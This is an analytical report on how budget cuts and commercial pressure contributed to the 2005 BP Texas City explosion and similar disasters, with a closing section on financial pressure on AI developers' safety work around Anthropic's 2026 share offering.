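The instruction about the storage tanks went wrong in a similar way. The lead operator believed he had said that the tanks for the lighter product were full. The board operator thought he meant the tanks for the heavier liquid, and so kept the tower's outlet closed. Staffing may have contributed, because the lead operator gave the instruction in a hurry while also looking after contractors and trainees, but a written instruction would have taken only a minute.

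The trailers matter more, because all 15 of the dead were in or near them. Without the trailers, the same explosion might have killed very few people. BP put them there because the site was across the road from the unit where the contractors were working and already had utility connections from a 2002 construction project.

In September 2004 a team reviewed the first trailer. Its members correctly noted that the trailer would stand within 350 feet of two process units, which required further analysis. None of them had been trained to do that analysis, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. People moved in that November, although two safety actions were still open and the unit's superintendent had never approved the plan. Early in 2005 the refinery put nine more trailers beside it without any review.

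Someone at BP's Whiting refinery had pointed out weaknesses in the siting workbook that same September, including how it treated blast damage to trailers. Texas City's staff dismissed the warning because their checklist mentioned the 350-foot distance. They seem to have treated it as a minimum distance, but it was only the threshold for requiring an analysis, which the team did not know how to do.

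Keeping the trailers nearby did save some money, and prosecutors counted the cost of housing contractors elsewhere as part of BP's gain. Better training might also have produced a better review. But the investigators describe no occasion when somebody asked for money to move the trailers and a manager refused, as happened with the flare. Moving them was clearly affordable. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s.

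### BP's objection and the reply

BP agreed that the accident was preventable but disputed the role of its budgets. In October 2006 the CSB blamed years of budget cuts in its preliminary findings. Ronnie Chappell, a BP spokesman, responded that BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions or a lack of spending as "a critical factor or immediate cause" (Snow 2006, Oil & Gas Journal). He added that maintenance spending had risen by 40 per cent over five years and was above the industry average per barrel of oil processed.

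The first point proves little, because investigators use "immediate cause" for the event that leads directly to an accident, such as a broken part or an operator's error, and a budget can hardly ever be that. By March 2007 BP was making a stronger claim. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that another spokesman said the company's investigation had not named funding as a root cause either. But BP was judging its own executives' decisions, and an outside inquiry with access to its files reached the opposite conclusion.

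The 40 per cent rise in the refinery's maintenance budget over five years is some evidence against underfunding, but it began near the bottom of a long decline, and much of the later increase was spent on breakdowns. Spending per barrel is also a misleading measure for a refinery in bad repair, because breakdowns reduce output. If a plant spends $100 million and processes 100 million barrels, it spends $1 a barrel. If breakdowns then cut its output to 80 million barrels, the same budget comes to $1.25 a barrel, which makes maintenance look better funded.

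Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, replied that BP had done "too little and too late". She said that executives in London had been told about the refinery's problems in audits and studies since 2002, and that BP had not spent the extra money on the core ones. According to Snow, she said that every successful company must contain its costs, but that it was irresponsible to cut maintenance at an ageing plant without thoroughly examining how this would affect the risk of a catastrophe.

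She was right on that narrower point. The refinery's rules required a formal safety check, called a management of change review, before it changed staffing or organisation. It reviewed some changes to individual jobs but never formally reviewed the budget cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been "less likely" if BP had assessed such changes, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

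Merritt went further at a press conference. According to EHS Today, someone asked whether the findings came down to continued cost-cutting despite repeated warnings, and she answered that this summed them up "extremely well". But that summary leaves out most of the findings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed four organisational causes: people did not report problems or learn from them, BP neglected major hazards in favour of personal safety, its leaders provided poor oversight and too few resources, and it did not assess the effects of major changes. Money is part of the third cause and also of the fourth, because the changes BP did not assess included budget cuts.

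Managers would also have had to spend any extra money on the right things. Those in charge aimed the 2003 repair programme mostly at infrastructure, and they might have spent a larger budget only on infrastructure such as docks.

### The same pattern at other sites

Three of BP's senior process safety specialists had already blamed cost targets for trouble at the company's Grangemouth refinery, where a large fire and two serious upsets occurred in 2000. In a 2004 article that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, they wrote that the refinery had concentrated on short-term cost reduction, reinforced by the targets in managers' performance contracts, and that safety was "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". Under this pressure, staff found it hard to ask the right questions and eventually stopped asking. Some inspections required by regulators did not take place.

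A company's employees rarely publish such an admission, and these employees had every reason to put it more gently. The UK Health and Safety Executive investigated separately and also found that too much emphasis on short-term costs and production had led to unsafe compromises over the plant's long-term reliability. These findings describe how the refinery was run, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular cut caused any one of the three incidents.

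The process safety manager at Texas City co-wrote the article with two others. BP's chief executive had promised in the company magazine in October 2000 that BP would learn from Grangemouth. Yet the CSB found that many managers, including executives, knew little about what had happened at Grangemouth. Ignorance of the general danger is therefore a weak excuse for the company, though it may be a fair one for some individuals.

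In March 2006 BP discovered that more than 200,000 gallons of oil had leaked from a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, the Alaskan oilfield it operated. The company had not sent an inspection device through that line since 1998. After a second leak in August, it shut down part of the field. At a congressional hearing the next year, members of the House of Representatives presented internal documents about pressure on the field's corrosion budget. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, concluded that cost-cutting had affected the pipelines' maintenance, though he acknowledged that the evidence was circumstantial.

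BP said the long gap between inspections arose because its engineers had thought corrosion unlikely in lines carrying oil with most of the water removed. Budget pressure could also have contributed. A tight budget forces a company to choose which pipes to inspect first, and if it misjudges the risk, it can neglect a pipe that is corroding.

A gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a shareholder-owned utility, exploded in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010 and killed eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US pipeline accidents, blamed a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that had failed to find it. Auditors for California's utility regulator separately found that PG&E had spent less on its gas transmission system than the regulator had allowed for in customers' bills, while earning more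 than its authorised return.

PG&E's underspending and its failure to find the bad weld are both well established, but the link between them is only inferred. PG&E's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless, so its engineers would not have been looking for a faulty seam there even with a larger budget. Pressure-testing every old pipe would have been expensive and would probably have found the weakness whatever the records said, but federal rules exempted pipes of this age from such tests.

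Trevor Kletz, the process safety engineer, described an accident that resembled Texas City even more closely. A distillation tower overfilled into a flare system, which failed and released liquid that caught fire. As at Texas City, nobody had completed instrument repairs, and the operators were tired and did not understand the process well enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that Kletz traced these weaknesses to cutbacks, retirements and reorganisation.

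Investigators do not always trace a vessel overflow to budget cuts. In September 2022, two workers died in a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, then operated by BP, after flammable liquid overflowed from process vessels. The main issues in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2024 report were overflow prevention, the handling of abnormal conditions, a flood of alarms, and learning from earlier accidents. Budget cuts were not among them, although the board had blamed BP's budgets in its 2007 report on the Texas City accident. The Toledo report called Texas City one of the accidents that everyone in the chemical industry should know about. The Toledo case shows that a company can repeat a well-known mistake for different reasons.

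### Accidents without shareholders

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about a minute after launch, and hot air entered through the damage on the way down. The board that investigated the accident found causes much like those at Texas City, including tight budgets and pressure to keep to a schedule, even though NASA is a government agency with no profits or share price.

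The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA had also promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers were counting down the days. Foam had struck shuttles before without causing a disaster, so managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for photographs of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

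A private contractor did much of the shuttle's routine work and could earn more by reducing costs, so there was some profit motive. But Congress and the White House set the budget, and NASA's own managers set the launch schedule and decided not to get the photographs.

State-owned companies have had deadly accidents too. In August 2012 an explosion at the Amuay refinery in Venezuela killed more than 40 people. PDVSA, the national oil company, owned the refinery, and its income paid for much of the government's social spending. Union leaders and outside engineers blamed poor maintenance, while the government alleged sabotage. Because of this dispute, Amuay is a poor test of what causes explosions, but it does show that a state can depend on an oil company's cash at least as much as shareholders do.

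These cases suggest that the underlying problem is broader than profit. An organisation with limited money or time and a visible production goal can meet that goal this year by neglecting work whose absence nobody will notice for a while. This is true of both a listed refinery and a space agency. Neither Repenning and Sterman's capability trap nor Rasmussen's account of drift requires shareholders.

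Profit still makes a difference, because it affects what happens when money is plentiful. NASA could not give itself a larger budget, whereas BP could have left more of Texas City's record 2004 profit at the refinery, but head office asked for another 25 per cent cut. A company that has to satisfy investors always has another use for money a plant does not spend, so good years do not automatically relieve the pressure. A government that takes its oil company's surplus creates the same problem.

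The remedy therefore depends on where the pressure comes from. Protecting a refinery from investors would not help if its managers still had a fixed budget and an unrealistic production target. A larger budget would have helped NASA more than it would help a company whose owners expect to receive any surplus.

### Why investigators nearly always find a cut

Investigators study plants that have exploded but seldom examine plants that made the same cost cuts and did not explode, so it is hard to tell whether a cut raised the risk or was simply common.

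As a made-up example, suppose that 80 per cent of refineries have cut maintenance in the past ten years. If the cuts have no effect on safety, about eight in ten explosions will still happen at refineries that made them. If the cuts double the risk of an explosion, about nine in ten will (1.6 ÷ 1.8). A reader with only ten accident reports could not tell which was true. They would also need to know how many refineries that had no explosion had made cuts.

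Some of what went wrong at Texas City was common. A survey published in 2002, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites, found that only 44 per cent of US chemical processing companies covered organisational changes in their safety reviews. Most of the others presumably reorganised at some point without a disaster. In 2005, BP's five US refineries had 22 blowdown systems, 17 of which handled flammable material.

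The Baker Panel's findings allow a partial comparison, because it found significant process safety problems at all five of those refineries. Only Texas City had an explosion on this scale, so the problems did not make a disaster inevitable. They could still have raised the risk at all five, since even a neglected refinery will usually go many years without a catastrophe. For the same reason, a company that cuts costs and has no accident has not shown that the cuts were safe.

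Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias because they know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know the outcome of an event rate that outcome as more likely than people who do not. A memo about a faulty alarm looks like a clear warning after an explosion, but it may have been one of 50 complaints on the day it arrived. A search as large as the CSB's would turn up some alarming documents at almost any old refinery.

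Warnings written before the accident are less open to this objection, and Texas City had several. On 15 March 2005 the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Eight days later an explosion killed 15 people. Federal records show ten deaths at the site in the previous 20 years. If deaths came singly and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would be slightly better than even. The plan's warning was justified, but it was not far from what the refinery's record already implied, and it did not identify an explosion as the likely cause. The safety manager came closer in February, when he wrote that he believed the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening".

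Investigators can reduce these problems by following one decision at a time. It helps if the decision-maker recorded the reason before the accident, the money was for a particular safeguard, and that safeguard then failed. The refusal to pay for the larger flare pipe meets all three conditions. The general cut in fixed costs meets only the first, because it affected hundreds of jobs, most of them unrelated to this tower.

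Comparing BP's refineries with each other would provide better evidence than another investigation of a single accident. Texas City accounted for 45 per cent of the process safety losses at all BP's refineries over the five years to 2004, and it had adopted the 1999 cuts with enthusiasm. That fits the profit-pressure explanation, but Texas City was also BP's largest refinery and unusually complex, so it would have had a large share of the losses anyway. A more direct test of the budget's effect would compare leaks and overdue repairs at Texas City before and after 1999 with those at the BP refinery whose leader refused the full cut, allowing for size and age.

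## Rules and arrangements meant to protect safety spending

One of BP's refineries did not make the full cost cut of 1999 because its leader refused. A company can't expect every site to have such a leader, so safety specialists have proposed arrangements that rely less on one person's courage. Companies and regulators have adopted many of them since 2005. There is little direct evidence that these arrangements prevent major accidents, mostly because such accidents are too rare for a count to show an effect.

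### Reviewing a cut before making it

The federal process safety standard, which OSHA enforces, requires a management of change review before a plant alters its equipment or procedures, but not before a merger, a staff cut or a budget cut. In 2007 the CSB asked OSHA to add all three. Before a manager makes cuts to meet a financial target, such a review forces them to list the jobs that nobody will do afterward.

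Suppose a manager proposes to cut a unit's inspectors from six to four, which would save $300,000 a year. The reviewers first ask for records of how the inspectors spend their time. They don't rely on job descriptions because a job title can mislead, as the training coordinator's did at Texas City. The records show that each inspector completes about 250 inspections a year, so six can do about 1,500, enough to cover the 1,380 scheduled. Four could do only about 1,000, leaving about 380 undone.

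The manager then has to say which 380 and what hazard each controls. Engineers look at past readings and failures and agree that the unit can safely drop 200, mostly on water pipes. They find no evidence that it can safely drop the other 180, some of which are on relief valves.

The reviewers also ask about the busiest weeks and other recent cuts. A turnaround adds 60 inspections to the year's total. If last year's cut in mechanics relied on inspectors to check contractors' repairs, that work has to be added too, but suppose it did not. The unit then needs 1,180 inspections in an ordinary year and 1,240 in a turnaround year, and five inspectors can do 1,250. The reviewers approve the loss of one post, on condition that the manager reports overdue inspections every month and refills the post if more than 20 are overdue. The company saves $150,000 instead of $300,000.

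The manager who gets credit for the saving should not be the one who approves it. In this example, the site's process safety manager has to sign off on it. Only the site's leader can overrule a refusal, and must do so in writing with a copy to a director.

Such a review can fail if managers ignore it, as they mostly did at BP's Texas City refinery when reviewers asked for a second board operator during startups. The refinery's process safety group already oversaw up to 2,000 reviews a year, and if every transfer of a mechanic needed one, people would soon treat the reviews as a formality. A company would do better to review only cuts that affect safety-critical work, and to review them properly. California has required refineries to assess staffing cuts in this way since 2017, so its results may eventually be compared with those of other states.

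### Making the risk visible

In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published RP 754, a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious releases and Tier 2 smaller ones. Tier 3 covers near misses, such as running a unit outside its safe limits, and Tier 4 covers the upkeep of safeguards, such as overdue inspections. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the first two tiers are suitable for public reporting and the other two are for a site's own use.

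Tier 3 might have helped at Texas City. If the refinery had set a limit on the tower's level, 15 of the 19 startups in the five years to March 2005 would have been recorded as near misses. A low injury rate could not have reassured executives who saw that figure, but they would still have needed to act on it.

The standard helps investors less, because the tiers meant for publication are lagging indicators. An outsider can learn that a refinery leaked but not that it has stopped inspecting its pipes. In Stein's model, managers cut maintenance because investors cannot see it, and RP 754 does little to make it visible.

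### Directors and bonuses

The CSB asked BP to appoint a non-executive director with refinery and process-safety experience. BP appointed several directors to oversee process safety, and its board began tracking fires, leaks and overdue inspections. A director with this background might well have asked why a refinery with a record low injury rate had so many releases, but only if they had seen the figures.

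In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Three years of reform after a famous inquiry had not been enough to prevent it. However, the US Chemical Safety Board had not yet accepted BP's response to its recommendations on directors, indicators or incident reporting, so the blowout is not a fair test of the finished arrangements.

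The same accident shows how badly a safety bonus can go wrong. Transocean, which owned the rig, told shareholders in 2011 that 2010, the year of the accident, had been its best year for safety by its statistical measures, and it paid its executives a safety bonus.

Making executives forfeit pay after a disaster does little by itself. In the earlier invented example, delaying a repair by a year adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of an accident. A manager with $1 million of deferred pay at stake would expect to lose $1,000 by delaying, so a $20,000 bonus for meeting the budget would outweigh the loss. Pay has to depend on something that happens every year, such as inspections checked by an outsider. A smaller bonus for meeting the budget would help too.

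### Protected budgets and the power to stop

Head office can protect a site's maintenance budget so that managers cannot cut it to meet a cost target. But breakdown repairs come out of the same budget. Suppose a site has a protected budget of $20 million and spends $12 million on scheduled work and $8 million on breakdowns. If breakdowns cost $11 million the next year, only $9 million is left for scheduled work, even though the budget is still $20 million. A company should therefore protect the scheduled work itself, by committing to a set number of inspections or crew hours.

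Someone also has to check that money meant for safety is spent on it. PG&E, the Californian gas utility, spent less on its pipelines than its regulator had allowed for. A regulator can remove the incentive to underspend by making a utility return whatever it does not spend. Jensen would rightly object that a manager with guaranteed money has no reason to look for waste. To provide a reason, a company could let a site keep what it saves and spend it on its repair backlog.

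If a spending cut has already left a unit in bad condition, someone can still refuse to start it. The CSB asked the Texas City refinery to repair malfunctioning equipment before any startup and to have a technically trained person present. A fixed rule like this is easier to use than a general right to object, because an operator doesn't have to win an argument when maintenance is already behind schedule. But supervisors at Texas City had signed off on unfinished checks, so someone who loses nothing if the startup is delayed should confirm the repairs.

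Most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. If a day's delay costs $500,000 and an explosion would cost $1.7 billion, stopping for a day is worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of explosion greater than about 1 in 3,400. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, 999 out of 1,000 such stops would have prevented nothing. If managers judge stops by whether anything turned out to be wrong, operators will soon learn not to make them. California's refinery rules help by giving the operator in charge legal authority to shut down a unit over a process safety hazard, but they can't protect operators from a manager's quiet disapproval.

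### Safety cases

Britain makes some companies justify their safety arrangements to a regulator before they operate. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required every offshore installation to have a safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that the operator has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case. Large chemical sites submit a similar safety report, and the regulator can stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

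OSHA's standard also requires companies to analyse their hazards, but they do not have to send the analysis to OSHA for approval. If OSHA doubts that a refinery has enough staff, it must usually find a breach of a particular rule, whereas under a safety case the company has to explain why four inspectors are enough.

The method depends on regulators who know enough to challenge the explanation, and on companies that write it honestly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. Britain's rules for major hazards on land did not prevent the incidents at Grangemouth in 2000. They may have prevented other accidents, but Britain and the United States differ in so many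 ways that comparing their accident records would not show whether they did.

### Penalties that do not wait for an accident

Liability and fines are meant to make neglect expensive, but a company may avoid paying for part of the loss it causes, and it pays only after a disaster. Regulators can improve on this by penalising neglect when they find it, because a manager is far more likely to face that kind of penalty than one that depends on an explosion. In October 2009, OSHA proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to correct hazards at Texas City that it had promised to correct after the explosion there.

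The weakness is that inspectors have to visit often enough and, like insurers, will notice missing equipment more easily than poor training.

### What happened to the CSB's recommendations

The CSB made 26 recommendations to nine organisations after Texas City. In its anniversary digest of 2025, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board classed 25 of them as closed. These are some of the main ones:

| What the CSB asked for | What followed | CSB's verdict |
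|---|---|---|
| API to keep occupied trailers away from hazards | A standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas | Acceptable action, 2008 |
| API to warn against open blowdown stacks | A 2014 standard that requires safer alternatives where a vapour cloud might explode | Acceptable action, 2016 |
| API to write a standard for process safety indicators | RP 754 | Acceptable alternative, 2022 |
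| BP to appoint a director with process safety expertise | Several directors to oversee process safety | Acceptable alternative, 2016 |
| OSHA to require reviews of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts | No change to the rule | Open, unacceptable response |

"Closed" means the CSB was satisfied with the response. In 22 cases it judged the organisation's action acceptable, and in three it accepted an alternative to what it had asked for. When it had asked for a standard, it could close the request once a suitable text existed, whether or not refineries followed the standard. Less is therefore known about conditions in the plants than 25 closures out of 26 might suggest.

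The trailer standard probably has the best claim to have saved lives, because distance and thick walls protect people even when every other safeguard has failed. In 2013, the refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, which had already moved its contractors' trailers off the site, began requiring blast-resistant trailers for turnarounds. Nobody died when the refinery exploded in 2018. An operator who had been in its thick-walled control room told investigators, "The money they spent right away we said was worth it."

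Of the recommendations, the open one deals most directly with financial pressure. At the CSB's request, the Center for Chemical Process Safety did issue guidelines on reviewing budget cuts and mergers, but they are voluntary.

A company can also ignore the CSB. A 2021 explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker, and the CSB sent the company five recommendations. By October 2026 the company had not replied to three letters, even though it had pleaded guilty that September to criminal charges over the accident, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*. Other companies cooperate, such as Didion Milling, which completed all nine recommendations it received after a 2017 dust explosion, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Flags Decommissioning Hazards After Fatal West Virginia H₂S Release*.

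### The American rules in late 2026

OSHA had been working to revise its process safety standard, and the revision could have included the missing reviews. In September 2025 it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The project was still on that list in the July 2026 agenda, and the standard remains in force without the change. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* explains that OSHA expects to take no new action on such items for at least 12 months.

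The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, which protects the public as well as workers. The rule has changed with each administration. The agency strengthened it in 2017, withdrew much of that in 2019 and restored many of the requirements in 2024. The 2024 requirements included outside audits, more thorough accident investigations and, at some plants, an assessment of safer technology. Most of the deadlines were more than two years away when the 2024 version took effect, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

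In February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove or weaken many of these requirements. The CSB has called the proposal "a significant step backwards". The EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May, and lawyers expect a final rule late in 2026, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*. Until then, companies must comply with the existing rule.

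The CSB's future is uncertain. President Trump's 2027 budget would close the agency, according to Safety+Health (2026). This is the sixth such attempt since 2017, and Congress has refused every time so far. A House subcommittee proposed cutting the agency's funding from $14 million to $8.2 million. On 26 May 2026, a tank ruptured at a pulp mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The full committee approved $14 million the following week, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

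The Senate has not yet agreed. A temporary law keeps federal agencies at their 2026 funding until 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), so the CSB is open and still publishing investigations. But its capacity is limited. It has fewer than 50 employees, and in May a member of Congress whose district includes Longview said that three board seats were vacant, according to Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

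### The case against stronger rules

The EPA argues mainly that its changes would save companies money. In the Office of Management and Budget's entry for the proposal, the agency estimates savings of $235 million to $242 million a year. It also argues that some requirements duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show they reduce accidents.

The cost argument is stronger than opponents of the proposal usually admit. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the changes, puts property damage from accidents at the plants covered by the rule at $6.74 billion since 2004, or roughly $300 million a year. Requirements that cost $240 million a year would have to prevent about four-fifths of that damage to pay for themselves through avoided property damage alone.

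Besides property damage, Earthjustice counts 113 deaths, more than 20,000 people who were injured or sought treatment, and about 764,000 who had to evacuate or stay indoors. A yearly average over two decades may also leave out the worst accident these plants could have. The requirements can be worthwhile without preventing four-fifths of accidents, but they do have to prevent a substantial share, and it is uncertain whether they would.

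The lack of data is a weaker argument, because major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a rule works. Regulators who insist on proof from accident data will remove good rules along with bad ones. Near misses and overdue inspections would provide evidence sooner, and RP 754 already defines suitable measures, but companies do not share most of those figures.

Companies also argue that they have every reason to prevent explosions without being told to. BP had such a reason and still did not build a flare, so a required review could have helped its own shareholders.

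A rule that requires a document will produce paperwork, but not necessarily safety, as the Nimrod case shows, and the engineers who write it could be checking relief valves instead. That is a good reason to require few reviews and give someone the power to refuse, rather than to require no reviews.

The White House uses the duplication argument against the CSB too, saying that the EPA and OSHA already investigate accidents. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replied in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that those agencies mainly look for violations, whereas the CSB can examine causes that no regulation covers. Texas City supports his point, because OSHA's rules did not require BP to review its budget cuts, so an inspector looking only for violations would have had little reason to study them. The CSB costs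 $14 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing one accident as costly as Texas City every 120 years.

### Accidents since 2005

The accident record since 2005 is mildly encouraging. When the EPA wrote its 2017 rule, it counted more than 1,500 accidents and nearly 60 deaths at covered plants in the ten years to 2013. Earthjustice counts just over 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths since 2004, which leaves about 1,300 accidents and 55 deaths for the next 12 years or so. On those figures, accidents fell from about 150 a year to about 110, and deaths from about six a year to between four and five.

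The fall in deaths may mean very little, because the earlier period probably includes the 15 people killed at Texas City. Without them, the two death rates would be almost the same. Property damage rose, from about $200 million a year to nearly $400 million before allowing for inflation. Companies report all these figures themselves, recent accidents may be missing, and the number of covered plants has changed.

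Nobody can tell from such totals which remedy helped. The standards on trailers, indicators and working hours came out within a few years of each other, while plants were closing, changing owners and installing better instruments. Refineries are only some of the covered plants, so even a large improvement in refining could go unnoticed in the total.

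## Commercial pressure and safety resources at AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their safety work includes testing models before release, preventing theft and misuse, and researching how to keep models under human control. Judging whether commercial pressure could erode that work requires knowing how strong the pressure is and how much the companies spend on safety. The pressure is much easier to document than the spending, especially at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private and has disclosed much less about its finances.

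### Anthropic's growth and its share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders had sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue.

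Anthropic's sales have grown very fast. The third-quarter figures below come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the rest come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
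| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company's value rose. The operating loss is a better measure of whether the business covers its costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to an operating loss in the third.

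At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has projected revenue of $190 to $200 billion in 2028. At its third-quarter pace, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, so it would have to nearly triple its sales to meet that projection.

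Investors also react quickly to signs that growth is slowing. In October, Anthropic disclosed some results at an event for investors. CNA's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses put AI frenzy to IPO test* (2026) reported that within about a week, some of them had lowered their valuation of the company from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Third-quarter revenue was 47 per cent higher than in the previous quarter. That would be excellent growth for almost any other company, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it disappointing by Anthropic's standards. Higher borrowing costs were also making investors cautious, so slower growth may explain only part of the fall. The shares then opened at $111.50, which took the valuation back to about $2 trillion.

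Outside shareholders cannot vote Anthropic's leaders out. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits.

This arrangement protects the founders' jobs, but they still have reasons to care about the share price, so Stein's argument about hidden cuts could still apply to them. Each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), though the founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. A low share price would also make raising money later more expensive,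 and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has already ordered.

### Computing bills that fall due whatever the sales

AI developers rent or buy large amounts of computing power to train models and run them for customers, and they have to order much of it years ahead. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed by November to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Other totals differ because they cover different dates and contracts. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion, including some conditional agreements. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion for computing capacity alone.

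Of the $895 billion, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace before paying salaries. Most customers pay according to how much they use Claude and can cut back quickly, but many of the computing contracts require payment regardless of use. If growth slows, Anthropic could run short of cash and default on some of its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that missing one obligation could put the company in default on others and cut off its access to computing power.

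None of this is likely to happen soon. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised roughly $105 billion more, before fees, by selling shares in November. It can therefore pay next year's computing bill even if revenue stops growing. The commitments mainly increase the pressure to grow in the years after that, since about half of the total is due by 2030.

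Fixed computing costs can help or hurt safety work, depending on demand. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have spare machines that it has already paid for, and lending them to safety researchers would cost little. When demand exceeds supply, the company can't sell any computing time that researchers use. Anthropic has acknowledged underestimating its computing needs in the past, so shortages have been a real problem. Safety researchers may therefore be better off in a slump than in a boom, as long as the company can still pay its bills.

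### Rivals' release dates

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the model soon took about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some potential investors in Anthropic's offering began to wonder whether the company would lose its lead among business customers.

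On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. A week later, Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before its share offering. Anthropic declined to comment. People familiar with the company's thinking also described discussions about how to balance spending on new models against investors' wish for earlier profits.

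One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days after the report, though Reuters had not named the model under discussion. The timing fits commercial pressure but is weak evidence about how carefully Anthropic tested the model, since testing could have begun long before Astra came out. Some investors told Reuters they did not see Astra as a serious threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

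OpenAI, by contrast, has postponed its share offering. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on 12 September that the company would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. The delay spares OpenAI from quarterly reporting for now. It may also have been convenient, since OpenAI's agents had recently been involved in a serious security incident and share prices in the industry were unsettled. OpenAI still has private investors, and by July it was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, so the delay removes only one source of pressure.

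### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must publish a prospectus that describes what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

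Anthropic warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also told investors that its directors' duties to the public might conflict with investors' financial interests.

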